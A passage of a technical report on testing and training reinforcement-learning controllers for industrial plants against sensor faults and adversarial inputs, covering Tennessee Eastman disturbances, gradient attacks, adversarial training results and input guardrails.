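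Most of the 57 were ransomware attacks, according to Ginter's *Consequential OT Breaches Dropped in 2025*, although attacks by states and political activists nearly doubled. Ransomware typically stops a plant by disabling its computers, so the number of attacks that fed false values to a controller would be even lower. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's October 2025 alert, *Internet-accessible industrial control systems (ICS) abused by hacktivists*, describes attacks of this kind, in which intruders tampered with pressure values at a water facility, a tank gauge at an oil and gas company, and temperature and humidity levels in a grain-drying silo. The manipulated tank gauge set off false alarms. None of these accounts mentions an attack designed to exploit a learned controller.

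A developer has good reason to expect faulty sensors and sticking valves, but much less reason to expect a skilled attacker. Worst-case examples can be worth making even where an attack is unlikely, because an ordinary fault sometimes produces the same readings as an attack.

### The Tennessee Eastman disturbances

Much of the research on bad input in chemical plants uses the list of disturbances that comes with the Tennessee Eastman simulation. The simulated plant has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper, and makes two liquid products from four gases. It has 41 measurements and 12 variables that a controller can adjust, and it is unstable without control. The revised version used in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) shuts the plant down if the reactor reaches 3,000 kPa or 175°C, or if the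 level in one of three vessels leaves its permitted range.

A user switches on a disturbance by number. *Explainability* (2021) lists the first 20:

| Type of change | Disturbances | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden step | IDV(1)–IDV(7) | Changed feed composition; warmer or cooler cooling water; loss of feed A |
| Random variation | IDV(8)–IDV(12), IDV(16)–IDV(18) | Fluctuating feed temperature; varying heat transfer in the reactor |
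| Slow drift | IDV(13) | Changing reaction kinetics |
| Sticking valve | IDV(14), IDV(15), IDV(19) | Reactor cooling water valve |
| Unknown | IDV(20) | Random variation of unstated origin |

Other works divide the list differently. *SensorSCAN* (2022) treats the last five faults as unknown, while *Benchmarking Domain Adaptation for Chemical Processes on the Tennessee Eastman Process* (2023) uses an extended set of 28 faults. Each fault in that set begins after 30 hours of normal running and comes in several strengths, from 25% to 100%.

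None of the 19 disturbances with a stated cause is a sensor fault. Even the "drift" in IDV(13) is a change in the chemistry, which the sensors measure correctly. The list covers actuator faults and unfamiliar conditions well, but a controller that has handled all 20 disturbances may never have received a false reading, so researchers have to add false readings separately. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), for instance, combines the disturbances with measurement noise and extra valve sticking.

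The severity of a disturbance also depends on how the plant is running. In *Autoencoder-assisted Feature Ensemble Net for Incipient Faults* (2024), the simulation could run for only seven hours under IDV(6), the loss of feed A. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management* reports that a basic controller kept the plant within its limits when the same feed was lost at normal production, but classes the loss at maximum production as a safety gap. The two papers used different versions of the simulation and may have used different disturbance strengths. A claim that a controller "handles IDV(6)" therefore means little without the production rate and the strength of the disturbance.

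IDV(6), the accidental loss of feed A, can also be used to approximate an attack. *On the Feasibility of Distinguishing Between Process Disturbances and Intrusions* (2017) compares it with a false command that closes the valve for feed A. The measured flow drops abruptly in both cases, and the curves are almost identical. Training a controller on the accidental loss therefore partly prepares it for the attack, although operators would need to respond to the two differently.

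### Replaying, injecting and randomising faults

The most realistic method is to replay a recorded incident. Essinger and colleagues point out that few recordings are available because companies gain nothing by publishing them. When they tested their valve-fault detector on a public collection of loop data, they had only seven confirmed cases of sticking and six loops with other problems. The recorded data also cannot change in response to a new controller's actions. Developers can partly solve this by taking only the error from the recording, such as the growing gap between a drifting gauge and a good one, and adding it to a simulator's readings. This requires a record of the true value, which most plants do not have.

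Fault injection creates errors from a formula. Xu and colleagues used a very simple version on indoor temperature readings. At each simulation step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the reading with a random value from the range of outdoor temperatures. Each replacement was independent of the last, so the errors were brief spikes rather than the lasting faults that Crowe and colleagues found in real buildings. Injecting a bias or a stuck value is no harder. The developer chooses a starting time and a size, and leaves the fault in place.

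A developer can simulate an actuator fault by inserting it between the controller and the simulated equipment. To make the tank's inlet valve stick, for example, the developer can hold the inflow at its last value until the command differs from it by more than 0.05 cubic metres a minute, then let the valve jump to the command. With the proportional rule, the level keeps cycling, rising slowly to about 2.66 m and falling to about 2.40 m after the valve jumps, even though every reading is correct.

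Developers can also vary the simulated process itself. Bloor, Torraca and colleagues (2024), in *PC-Gym*, a set of simulated chemical processes for testing RL, write the process as

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t)$$

where $w_t$ contains the disturbances and uncertain parameters. Randomisation means drawing new values of $w_t$ for each training run. For the tank, these might be an outflow between 0.15 and 0.25 cubic metres a minute and a slightly different cross-section. The policy then has to work across the whole range, which makes genuine changes in the plant less unfamiliar. But somebody has to choose the range, and a policy may still fail just outside it. The tool can also add measurement noise, and in its basic benchmark runs noise is the only source of uncertainty.

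### Searching for the worst error

All these methods draw examples without regard to the controller's weaknesses. Gradient methods search for an error that harms a particular model. Neural networks are differentiable, so a developer with access to the policy can calculate how its action would change if each reading rose slightly. Let $L$ measure the harm done by the action, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error allowed on any sensor. The one-step method, known as the fast gradient sign method, moves every reading by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases $L$:

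$$\tilde y = y + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_y L(\pi(y))\big)$$

The repeated method, projected gradient descent, starts from $\tilde y^{(0)} = y$, or a random point near it, takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recalculates the gradient after each one:

$$\tilde y^{(i+1)} = \operatorname{Clip}_{\varepsilon}\Big\{\tilde y^{(i)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_y L(\pi(\tilde y^{(i)}))\big)\Big\}$$

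The clipping step pulls back any reading that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value. *Adversarial Machine Learning Beyond the Image Domain* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) describes the one-step method as fast but weak, and repeated steps as much stronger.

Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, applied both methods to neural networks that diagnose Tennessee Eastman faults. They also attacked the networks without access to their internals. To do this, they trained a copy on a network's inputs and outputs, then calculated gradients from the copy. Keeping a policy secret therefore gives limited protection if an attacker can observe its inputs and outputs.

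Fault diagnosis has a correct answer, so $L$ can measure how wrong the network is. A controller has no single correct action, so the developer has to choose what counts as harm. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) includes a definition of an attack as a search for the bounded error that changes the model's output most. In a plant, that error may not be the most harmful one. An error that made the tank's controller shut off the inflow would change its action a great deal, but it could not make the tank overflow.

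The formulas also cover only one moment at a time, while damage in a plant usually develops over many steps. A second learned agent can plan further ahead. Its policy chooses a disturbance within fixed bounds at each step, and its reward is the negative of the controller's. Through trial and error in the simulator, it might learn that a small error does most harm when the tank is already nearly full. It can alter the readings or the process itself, for example by reducing the outflow. It doesn't need gradients of the plant model, but it needs a great many simulated runs. Because it learns the weaknesses of one particular controller, it may have to be retrained if that controller changes.

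### Why random noise does not replace worst-case examples

The tank shows how much the pattern of an error matters. Let the controller use the same proportional rule, and let the gauge be wrong by at most 0.3 m. If $e_t$ is the distance of the true level from its 2.5 m target and $n_t$ is the error in the reading, then combining the rule with the tank equation gives

$$e_{t+1} = 0.9\,e_t - 0.1\,n_t$$

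Suppose first that the gauge reads either 0.3 m too high or 0.3 m too low each minute, with equal probability. Pozdnyakov and colleagues used this kind of random error as their simplest attack. The high and low errors largely cancel, so the level still averages 2.5 m and typically strays from it by only about 7 cm.

Now suppose the gauge reads 0.3 m too low every minute. Setting $n_t = -0.3$ and $e_{t+1} = e_t$ gives $e_t = 0.3$, so the level settles at 2.8 m, covering nine-tenths of that distance in 22 minutes. The reading returns to 2.5 m and shows no sign of the error. Adding the integral term of a PID controller would not help, because that term also drives the reading, not the true level, to the target.

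No sequence of errors within the 0.3 m bound can push the level from its target to above 2.8 m, so the constant error is the worst case. The one-step gradient method finds this error immediately. The rule adds inflow when the reading falls, so the method lowers the reading by the full 0.3 m every time to raise the level. Random noise is very unlikely to raise the level nearly that far. The quickest way for it to get from 2.5 m to 2.77 m is 22 low readings in a row, which has a chance of about one in four million.

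A policy could therefore train on noise for a very long time without encountering the constant error of a miscalibrated gauge. It might also learn to average several readings, which is often the best response to noise but does not remove this kind of error.

### Which examples could really happen

A search for the worst error can easily produce readings that no plant would generate. If a gradient method changes all 41 Tennessee Eastman measurements independently, the resulting flows, levels and pressures will probably be physically inconsistent. Training on such input may waste time or make the policy too cautious.

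Which examples are plausible depends on the kind of bad input. In genuine but unfamiliar conditions, related sensors must agree: if the tank's inflow and outflow are equal, its level can't fall. Physical quantities can also change only so fast. If the inlet valve can pass at most 0.6 cubic metres a minute, the true level can't rise by more than 0.2 m in a minute. A faulty sensor's readings are not bound by either rule. They may jump by a metre at once and disagree with every instrument around it, so a developer who removed all inconsistent examples would remove many realistic sensor faults.

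An attacker may want the false readings to agree with one another, but can probably change only some of the rig's or plant's readings. Zizzo and colleagues recommend stating which signals an attacker can reach, how much the attacker knows about the process, when the attack can start, and whether a person is also watching. Their example uses data from a water treatment test rig, including an attack meant to make a tank overflow. A neural network monitored the rig by predicting its sensor readings, and it normally detected the attack. The researchers then let the attacker alter the actuator readings sent to the monitor, but not the sensor readings. With complete knowledge of the monitor and the process, the attacker kept the monitor's prediction error below the alarm threshold. When the manipulation stopped, the actuator readings jumped back to their true values and the error rose sharply.

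Zizzo and colleagues acknowledge that this attacker was unusually powerful, and found that knowing how the process would develop was crucial. Without that knowledge, an attacker can only choose the most useful false value for the next moment. Examples made with full knowledge therefore show what is possible rather than what a typical intruder could do. The attack also targeted a monitor, and misleading a controller may require different changes.

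### From the simulator to the plant

Injected faults, randomised parameters and searches by a second agent all depend on a model of the process, and many processes have none. Desborough and Miller estimated that dynamic models existed for far less than 1% of ordinary control loops, because each one required expensive tests on the running plant. They also noted that supposedly identical machines behave slightly differently. Even a good model can go out of date. In one example, an environmental team tightened the seals on leaking valves to reduce emissions. Weeks later, operators complained that the loops were sluggish and oscillating, and a technician had to loosen the seals again.

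If the simulator is inaccurate, a second agent may find a disturbance that does damage only because of the error, and the controller then learns to defend against something that cannot happen. The agent will also miss any weakness that depends on equipment the simulator leaves out. The simulator's safety systems may be unrealistic too. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management*, the simulated interlocks act on the true state of the plant, so a stuck gauge can never disable them the way one disabled the alarms at Buncefield.

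One remedy is to continue training on the real process, as Zhuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) do in *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* to reduce the mismatch between model and plant. This can improve a policy in the conditions the plant operates in. But a plant that is kept out of dangerous conditions supplies little new data about them, so the policy's behaviour during a serious fault will still depend mostly on the simulator.

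## Training a controller against an adversary

In adversarial training, a second program, the adversary, disturbs the process or its signals while the policy learns, in whatever way currently harms the policy's performance most. In several experiments, policies trained this way coped much better with attacks, and some also did better in normal operation. But the results depend heavily on how strong the adversary is and what it is allowed to do, and they come from simulated grids, robots, cars and games.

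### The objective and the budget

Ordinary RL looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward $J(\pi)$. In adversarial training the total also depends on the adversary $\nu$, and the aim becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{B}}\;J(\pi,\nu),\qquad J(\pi,\nu)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

The reward $r_t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ are the same as in ordinary RL, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the remaining randomness, such as changes in the feed. The adversary $\nu$ is a rule that chooses a disturbance $\delta_t$ at every step, and $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of adversaries that stay within a budget. For each policy, the inner minimum finds the adversary that leaves it the least reward. The outer maximum then selects the policy that earns the most reward against its own worst adversary.

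The adversary's budget is usually a cap on the size of each disturbance, $\|\delta_t\|\le\varepsilon$, but it can also cover a stretch of time. Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared an attacker with a fixed budget for each step to one that could spread the same total over a window of several steps. The second did significantly more damage because it could plan around the system's dynamics. Lee and colleagues note that a budget can represent a physical limit, such as the energy needed to move an actuator, or the largest change that would escape notice. For a level gauge, a developer might use the largest error that could build up between calibrations.

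Developers usually cannot calculate the inner minimum exactly for a neural network policy, so they use the strongest adversary they can find. A good score against that adversary does not guarantee a good score against a stronger one.

### One round of training

In their survey, Schott and colleagues describe the standard procedure, which starts from a policy that has already learned to work in normal conditions:

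1. Freeze the policy. Run the simulator with the adversary active, and adjust the adversary so that the policy's total reward falls.
2. Freeze the adversary. Run the simulator again, and adjust the policy so that its total reward rises.
3. Go back to the first step with the new policy, and continue until the results settle down.

Developers typically update the adversary more times per round than the policy. If the adversary is a gradient attack, it has no parameters to train, so the first step of each round is only to recalculate the attack from the current policy.

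The example tank shows why one round is not enough. Let the policy be the earlier proportional rule with one adjustable number $s$, the level it aims for:

$$u_t = 0.2 + 0.2\,(s - y_t)$$

The adversary may shift the gauge reading by up to 0.6 m. The reward each minute is $-(h_t-2.5)^2$, minus 10 if the level is above the 3.0 m limit. Ordinary training gave $s=2.5$.

In the first round, the adversary learns to hold the reading 0.6 m too low, and the level settles at 3.1 m, at a cost of 10.36 per minute. The policy adapts by lowering $s$ to 1.9, which brings the true level back to 2.5 m and the cost to zero. But the policy has only learned to cancel this particular error. In the second round, the adversary holds the reading 0.6 m too high instead, and the level drops to 1.3 m. If the policy again adapts fully, it raises $s$ to 3.1, and the level would then exceed the tank's limit even with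 an accurate gauge.

Schott and colleagues warn in their survey of this kind of cycle, in which a policy fits the latest adversary too closely and can no longer handle earlier ones. Training also suffers if the adversary changes too quickly, because the policy never has a stable task to learn. One remedy is to keep a collection of adversaries, including old versions, and train against a mixture of them. If the tank's policy faces the low and the high error equally often, it settles on $s=2.4$. The level then stays between 1.8 m and 3.0 m as long as the gauge's error is within 0.6 m, but it is 10 cm below target when the gauge is working properly.

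### Readings, actions and the process itself

An adversary can act at different points in the control loop, and the policy learns something different in each case.

| What the adversary changes | In symbols | Example in the tank | What training can teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | $u_t=\pi(y_t+\delta_t)$ | The gauge reads low | To rely less on any one misleading signal |
| Actions | $u_t=\pi(y_t)+\delta_t$ | The valve lets in more than the command | To leave room for inaccurate actuators |
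| The process | $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t,w_t)$, with $w_t$ chosen by the adversary | The outflow falls when the tank is nearly full | To recover from bad conditions |

Attacks on readings need particular care in a plant. Much of the research on them began with camera images, in which one pixel hardly matters, but a plant's policy may have only a few dozen readings, each carrying a lot of information. Schott and colleagues point out that errors in such readings do more harm than errors in pixels, and can remove information the policy needs to do the task at all.

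Some adversaries that change the process are also limited in how fast they can change it, so each disturbance can differ only slightly from the last. This seems to suit plants, where heat exchangers foul and catalysts age gradually. Without the limit, an adversary might switch a catalyst between new and exhausted from one minute to the next.

Training against one kind of disturbance does not necessarily protect against combinations. In work described in the survey by Schott and colleagues, Erdem and Üre (2025) let an adversary split one budget between disturbing a policy's readings and disturbing its actions. Policies trained against only one kind of attack remained vulnerable to the mixture, while those trained against the mixture withstood both kinds, separately and together.

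### The early experiments

The experiment closest to industrial control used power grids. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) studied the winning controller from a 2020 competition in running a simulated grid. The controller could change the connections between power lines and the output of generators. It acted every five minutes for up to three days on a grid with 36 substations and 59 lines.

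Their adversary could cut power lines once every 50 steps, or roughly every four hours, and could target about a sixth of the lines. The researchers excluded lines whose loss would cause an immediate blackout, since a controller could learn nothing from those attacks. They trained the controller for 100 epochs in normal conditions, then for another 100 with the adversary active. The adversary stayed fixed throughout, so they used only the second step of the procedure above and did not alternate. For comparison, they also trained versions against random cuts and against random cuts that favoured heavily loaded lines.

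The table gives each version's score, followed in parentheses by the average number of hours before a blackout, out of a maximum of 72. A score of 100 means perfect operation, and a controller that does nothing on an unattacked grid scores 0.

| Trained against | No attack | Random cuts | Cuts favouring loaded lines | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41 (62) | −72 (5) | −73 (4) | −77 (4) |
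| Random cuts | 42 (62) | −60 (9) | −51 (12) | −86 (2) |
| Cuts favouring loaded lines | 45 (65) | −69 (8) | −55 (9) | −83 (3) |
| Learned adversary | 56 (72) | −24 (26) | −16 (35) | −39 (28) |

Training against the learned adversary gave the best result in every column. It even prepared the controller for random cuts better than training on random cuts did. Longer training probably doesn't fully explain the improvement in test runs without attacks, since the versions trained on random cuts improved much less. Those runs still included line outages from maintenance and accidents, so practice with outages would have helped there too.

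The controller was still far from safe under attack. It kept the grid running for 28 hours instead of four, but a blackout usually followed. The test may also have been too easy, because the controller faced the same learned adversary in training and testing. Pan and colleagues do not report training a new adversary against the improved controller, which is what the max-min objective calls for and what a determined attacker would do.

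They found that an adversary could be effective against controllers it had not trained on. An adversary trained against the competition winner cut the winner's score from 48 to −82 and the third-placed controller's from 3 to −65. One trained against a much weaker controller cut the winner's score only to −23, apparently because a poor controller fails so easily that an adversary has little need to find good attacks. This is a reason for developers to start with a competent policy. Another is that Pan and colleagues had trouble training a policy from scratch with the adversary present.

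A year earlier, *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training* (Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) had tested the method on corrupted actuator commands in Lunar Lander, a simple game in which a controller fires engines to land a spacecraft. Each of the two engine commands ranges from −1 to 1, and the attacker could shift a command by up to 1, half its range. At every step, a gradient attack moved the commands towards actions to which the policy assigned low probability, on the assumption that these would earn little reward. One version of the attack concentrated the change on one engine, and the other spread it more evenly.

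| | No attack | Concentrated attack | Spread attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.21 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Trained against the concentrated attack | 2.21 | 2.39 | not reported |
| Trained against the spread attack | 1.74 | not reported | 2.00 |

Scores below 1 meant the lander had crashed or flown off the screen. Scores between 1 and 2.5 meant it had landed but left its engine running, and higher scores meant a proper landing. Adversarial training restored most or all of the performance lost under attack, but training against the spread attack reduced the normal score by about a fifth.

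Both adversarially trained controllers did better under attack than without it. A likely reason is that the attack was active at every training step, so the controllers had learned to fly a lander whose commands were always wrong. In a plant, that would be like tuning a controller for a broken valve and then installing it on a working one. The survey by Schott and colleagues recommends alternating attacks with normal running, and starting with infrequent attacks, so that the policy doesn't lose what it had already learned.

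### A bound on the loss for the Tennessee Eastman model

Both experiments measured performance against particular attacks. With a simple enough model of the process, theory can cover every attack within a class. Ramasubramanian, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Safety-Critical Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances*, applied this approach to a linear approximation of the Tennessee Eastman process, with eight state variables and four inputs:

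$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Dw_t,\qquad z_t=C_tx_t+E_tu_t,\qquad u_t=-K_tx_t$$

The attacker chooses the disturbance $w_t$. The output $z_t$ combines the deviations and control effort that the operator wants to keep small, weighted by $C_t$ and $E_t$. The matrices $A$, $B$ and $D$ describe the plant, and the matrix $K_t$ is the controller. The algorithm calculates $K_t$ from the other matrices, without trial and error.

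The safety condition limits how much the plant can amplify a disturbance. Over a whole run, the size of the output divided by the size of the disturbance must stay below a chosen number $\gamma$ (unrelated to the discount factor in RL). The example tank's original rule satisfies such a condition. If the tank starts on target, the sum of its squared level errors never exceeds the sum of the squared gauge errors, so the ratio is at most 1.

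At each step, the controller acts and the attacker adds a disturbance. Only then does the controller learn the current costs. The algorithm averages them with the earlier ones and solves a matrix equation for the next $K$. Ramasubramanian and colleagues proved that if the first controller is stable and meets the safety condition, so do all the later ones. They also bounded the regret $R(T)$, the gap in cost between the controller in use after $T$ steps and the best fixed controller chosen with hindsight:

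$$R(T)\le c_1\log T + c_2$$

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the plant. Because of the logarithm, running ten times as long adds only a fixed amount to the bound. In simulation, the regret stayed below this bound under arbitrary bounded disturbances and under an attack that temporarily cancelled the controller's actions.

The second attack also shows that the guarantee may do little to protect the physical plant. This process is unstable, so deviations grow while the actions are cancelled. In the model, the disturbance that cancels the actions grows too. The guarantee limits only the ratio of the deviations to the disturbance, so the reactor could exceed its pressure limit while the guarantee still holds. The proof also needs an exact linear model, complete measurements of the state and a technical assumption that removes a difficult term. A real reactor would not behave like the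 linear model far from its usual operating point, where protection matters most.

### What robustness costs

Protecting the tank's controller against the adversary made it 10 cm less accurate. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable in principle, because ordinary training directly maximizes the score under normal conditions. When adversarial training raises that score, as in the grid experiment, ordinary training must not have found the best policy. Tan and colleagues suggest that disturbances can help by exposing a policy to situations it would not otherwise have explored.

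Results from 2025 show how much the cost depends on the method. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, returned to the problem of corrupted actions but did not train a separate adversary. Many RL algorithms already use a critic, a network that estimates the total future reward of taking an action $u$ in a state $x$. Nie and colleagues added a second critic that assumes the worst allowed error in every future action:

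$$Q_{\text{adv}}(x,u)=r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}Q_{\text{adv}}\big(x',\,\pi(x')+\delta\big)\Big]$$

Here $x'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The minimum also applies at $x'$ and every later state, so the estimate accounts for an attacker who plans ahead. Training then improves a weighted mixture of the ordinary and worst-case estimates. When improving one estimate would change the policy in a way that conflicts with improving the other, the algorithm removes the conflicting part of each change. Without this step, the results were worse on every robot in the table below.

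The table compares this method with three others on simulated robots that learn to walk or run. Each cell gives the score without an attack, then the score under the strongest attack. The third column shows results for a 2019 method by Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, which trains a policy and an adversary together.

| Simulated robot | Ordinary training | Random action noise | Policy and adversary together | Worst-case critic |
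|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 5,330 / 2,130 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 11,167 / 2,902 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,887 / 778 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 / 740 | 3,830 / 1,064 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |

Policies trained together with an adversary lost most of their normal performance on two of the four robots, and on those two they also did worse under attack than ordinary policies. The worst-case critic improved performance on all four robots, both in normal conditions and under attack. This test was harder than the power-grid test because the researchers calculated the strongest attack separately for each policy, but even the best policies lost between 54% and 75% of their normal score under that attack. A process engineer would regard a controller that loses half its performance as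 failed, even if it is much better than the alternative.

Adversarial training also needs more computation. According to the survey by Schott and colleagues, a one-step gradient attack needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the backward pass takes about twice as long. Ten gradient steps therefore take about as much computation as 30 ordinary decisions. A learned adversary needs little computation once trained, but training it requires extra simulator runs. If it gets more updates than the policy, and each update takes the same amount of simulation, the total amount of simulation more than doubles. Many developers also repeat the whole process at several attack strengths to find one that works.

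### When the adversary is too strong

A controller learns little from training against an adversary that always wins. If the tank's gauge could be wrong by more than 1.5 m, the adversary could make the tank either overflow or run dry, whatever level $s$ the rule aimed for. Every choice of $s$ would end in failure, so the reward would barely indicate which was better. The grid experiment prevented a similar problem by limiting which lines the adversary could cut and how often.

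The right attack strength can also vary within a single run. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi et al., 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. A traveller in open country can lose nearly all sight of the surroundings and still recover, but on the bridge the same loss is fatal. If another route exists, an attack near the bridge teaches the policy to take that route. Otherwise, the attack has to weaken near the bridge or the policy will never learn to cross.

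Their method therefore sets a different strength for each situation. The attack must leave a fraction $\alpha$ of the difference between normal and worst-case reward within reach:

$$Q_{\text{attacked}}\ge Q_{\text{worst}}+\alpha\,(Q_{\text{normal}}-Q_{\text{worst}})$$

Each $Q$ is the total reward that the best-adapted policy could still earn from that point. If the normal value is 100, the worst-case value is 20 and $\alpha$ is 0.6, the attack must leave at least 68 attainable. A higher $\alpha$ allows less harm, from the worst case at $\alpha=0$ to none at $\alpha=1$. The best-adapted policy isn't known in advance, so the algorithm substitutes a slowly updated copy of the current policy. A critic estimates how much reward would remain attainable at each attack strength, and the algorithm uses these estimates to adjust the attack.

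In tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated robot, with attacks on its readings, values of $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 was best. The resulting policy did better under attack than policies trained at a constant or randomly varying strength, and it kept more of its normal performance. The evidence is thin because the tests covered only one robot, with three training runs per setting. The training also took 30 million simulated steps, starting from a policy that already worked. A controller that acts once a minute would need 57 years to take that many steps, so this kind of training is possible only with a fast simulator.

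### Attacks that were not part of training

Training against a strong attack also seems to protect a controller from weaker attacks of the same kind. The grid controller trained against an adversary that learned which lines to cut also did better when lines were cut at random. Nie and colleagues' policies, trained against the worst action errors, also performed better than the alternatives under random errors.

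When Schott and colleagues trained policies against attacks of one constant strength, each policy did well at that strength but not at much higher or lower ones. This matters in a plant because the error in a drifting gauge grows gradually from small to large. Training at random strengths gave broader protection, though less than a method that adapted the strength to the situation.

There is little reason to expect adversarial training to protect a controller against an entirely different kind of fault from those it trained on. Mixed attacks on readings and actions defeated policies that had trained against only one of the two. The grid results don't show how the controller would respond if a line were intact but its meter had failed. Developers who want a controller to survive both a sticking valve and a drifting gauge should probably include both in its training.

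### Filtering the readings instead

Some recent defences try to clean up the policy's input without changing the policy itself. Strictly speaking, these are guardrails, but researchers often test them against the same attacks. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) combines three filters for a simulated self-driving car. One adds a little random noise to break up the attacker's pattern. The other two rebuild each reading from patterns in normal data, one with a small neural network and the other with a standard statistical method. The policy receives the average of the three results.

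| | Motorway: reward | Motorway: collision rate | Merging: reward | Merging: collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30.63 | 0.03 | 11.93 | 0.01 |
| Attack, no filter | 5.87 | 0.50 | 2.90 | 0.69 |
| Attack, best single filter | 7.15 | 0.24 | 8.07 | 0.39 |
| Attack, all three filters | 18.38 | 0.09 | 11.49 | 0.02 |

The combination did far better than any single filter, and it required no retraining of the policy. However, the attack used the policy's gradients and did not account for the filters. An attacker who knew about the filters could include them in the calculation and might get much better results. The comparison also has no scores for the filters on clean readings, so their effect on normal driving is unknown.

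*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) introduces a benchmark that runs attacks and defences in a standard way, because researchers had been testing them with incompatible code and settings. It includes three gradient attacks and seven filters, and the first results covered 192 combinations on Lunar Lander and a driving simulator. Some common defences did more harm than the attacks they were meant to stop. The most consistent defence was one of the simplest, a moving average of the last three readings.

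A moving average reduces errors that change quickly, but not the tank's constant gauge error. It would also add about one step of delay, bringing a loop closer to the point where it starts to oscillate. The ranking of defences in a driving game may therefore be a poor guide to their ranking in a plant.

### How close the evidence comes to a plant

All of these experiments were simulated. The power grid simulation modeled a real industrial task in detail, while the Tennessee Eastman study used a simplified model of a chemical process. The rest of the evidence comes from walking robots, cars and a lunar lander.

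Simulated robots run quickly and let researchers compare results, but they differ from a plant in ways that probably affect the outcome. A walking robot makes many decisions a second and falls over almost at once if they are bad, so an algorithm can connect an attack with its consequences fairly easily. In a distillation column, the effect of a bad action may take hours to appear. The robots also have no PID loops beneath them and no interlocks above them. In a plant, those layers might absorb many of the attacks that do most harm in the published tests, but miss the slow errors that stay within every limit. PC-Gym, the set of simulated chemical processes described earlier, would be a sensible place to test this.

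### Random faults or an adversary

The main alternative is to train on faults drawn at random. This needs no second learner, so it avoids the instability that one can cause, and developers can choose the faults from maintenance records. Its results in these experiments were mixed. Training on random line cuts hardly improved the grid controller and left it slightly worse against the learned adversary. Training with random action noise made the simulated ant much more resistant to the strongest attack but didn't help HalfCheetah.

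The results of training on random faults depend heavily on how the developer draws them. Fresh noise every minute almost never produces the tank's worst case. If the developer instead draws one constant gauge error at the start of each run, uniformly between 0.3 m too low and 0.3 m too high, about one run in 20 will have an error within 10% of the worst low reading, and the policy will get plenty of practice with it. Anyone who knows that gauges drift can make this change without an adversary.

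Random faults are a better choice than an adversary when the likely faults are few and well known, such as stuck gauges and sticking valves. They are also better when the simulator is slow or inaccurate, because training against an adversary takes many more runs and the adversary may exploit the simulator's errors.

Training against an adversary is worthwhile when the harm comes from rare combinations or precise timing. In the grid experiment, the adversary could cut one of about ten lines on each of up to 17 occasions, which allows roughly $10^{17}$ sequences of attacks. Random sampling could not cover them all, and the most harmful cut depended on the state of the grid at the time. A large plant with many connected units may have the same problem, as may any site that must plan for a skilled attacker.

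A developer can also use these methods in sequence, training the controller first in normal conditions, then on random faults, and finally against an adversary of moderate strength. However the controller was trained, the final test needs a new adversary trained to attack the finished version, because the controller may simply have memorised the old adversary's weaknesses.

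## Checking sensor readings before the controller uses them

An input guardrail checks each reading before the policy uses it. If a reading fails the check, the guardrail can substitute an estimate, hold the last good value, alert an operator or hand over to the fallback controller. The table lists the main checks, from simple to complex.

| Check | What goes in | What triggers it | Suitable response |
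|---|---|---|---|
| Range limit | One reading | A value outside the possible range | Hold the last value briefly, then alarm |
| Rate limit | Two successive readings | A change faster than expected | Hold the last value briefly, then alarm |
| Voting | Several sensors for one quantity | One sensor disagrees with the others | Use the middle value and request a repair |
| Balance check | Levels, flows or temperatures | Readings that don't add up over time | Alarm, and estimate the value from the balance |
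| Learned anomaly detector | Many readings, often over several minutes | A pattern unlike normal records | Alarm, or substitute a prediction |
| Training-range test | Readings, often with recent actions | Conditions unlike the training data | Warn the operator or hand over |

### Range limits, rate limits and voting

For the example tank, a range limit might reject any level below zero or above the top of the tank. A rate limit might reject any reading that differs from the last one by more than 0.02 m. Under the proportional rule, the level moves that fast only when it is more than 0.2 m from its target. These limits require almost no computation and catch a gauge whose reading suddenly jumps or drops to zero.

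Holding the last good value is safe only for a short time. Suppose the tank's outflow doubles to 0.4 cubic metres a minute. The level falls by 0.1 m a minute, and the rate limit rejects every true reading. If the guardrail keeps supplying the old value of 2.5 m, the policy keeps the inflow at 0.2 cubic metres a minute and the tank empties in 25 minutes. In their cooling trials, Luo and colleagues set a time limit on gap-filling.

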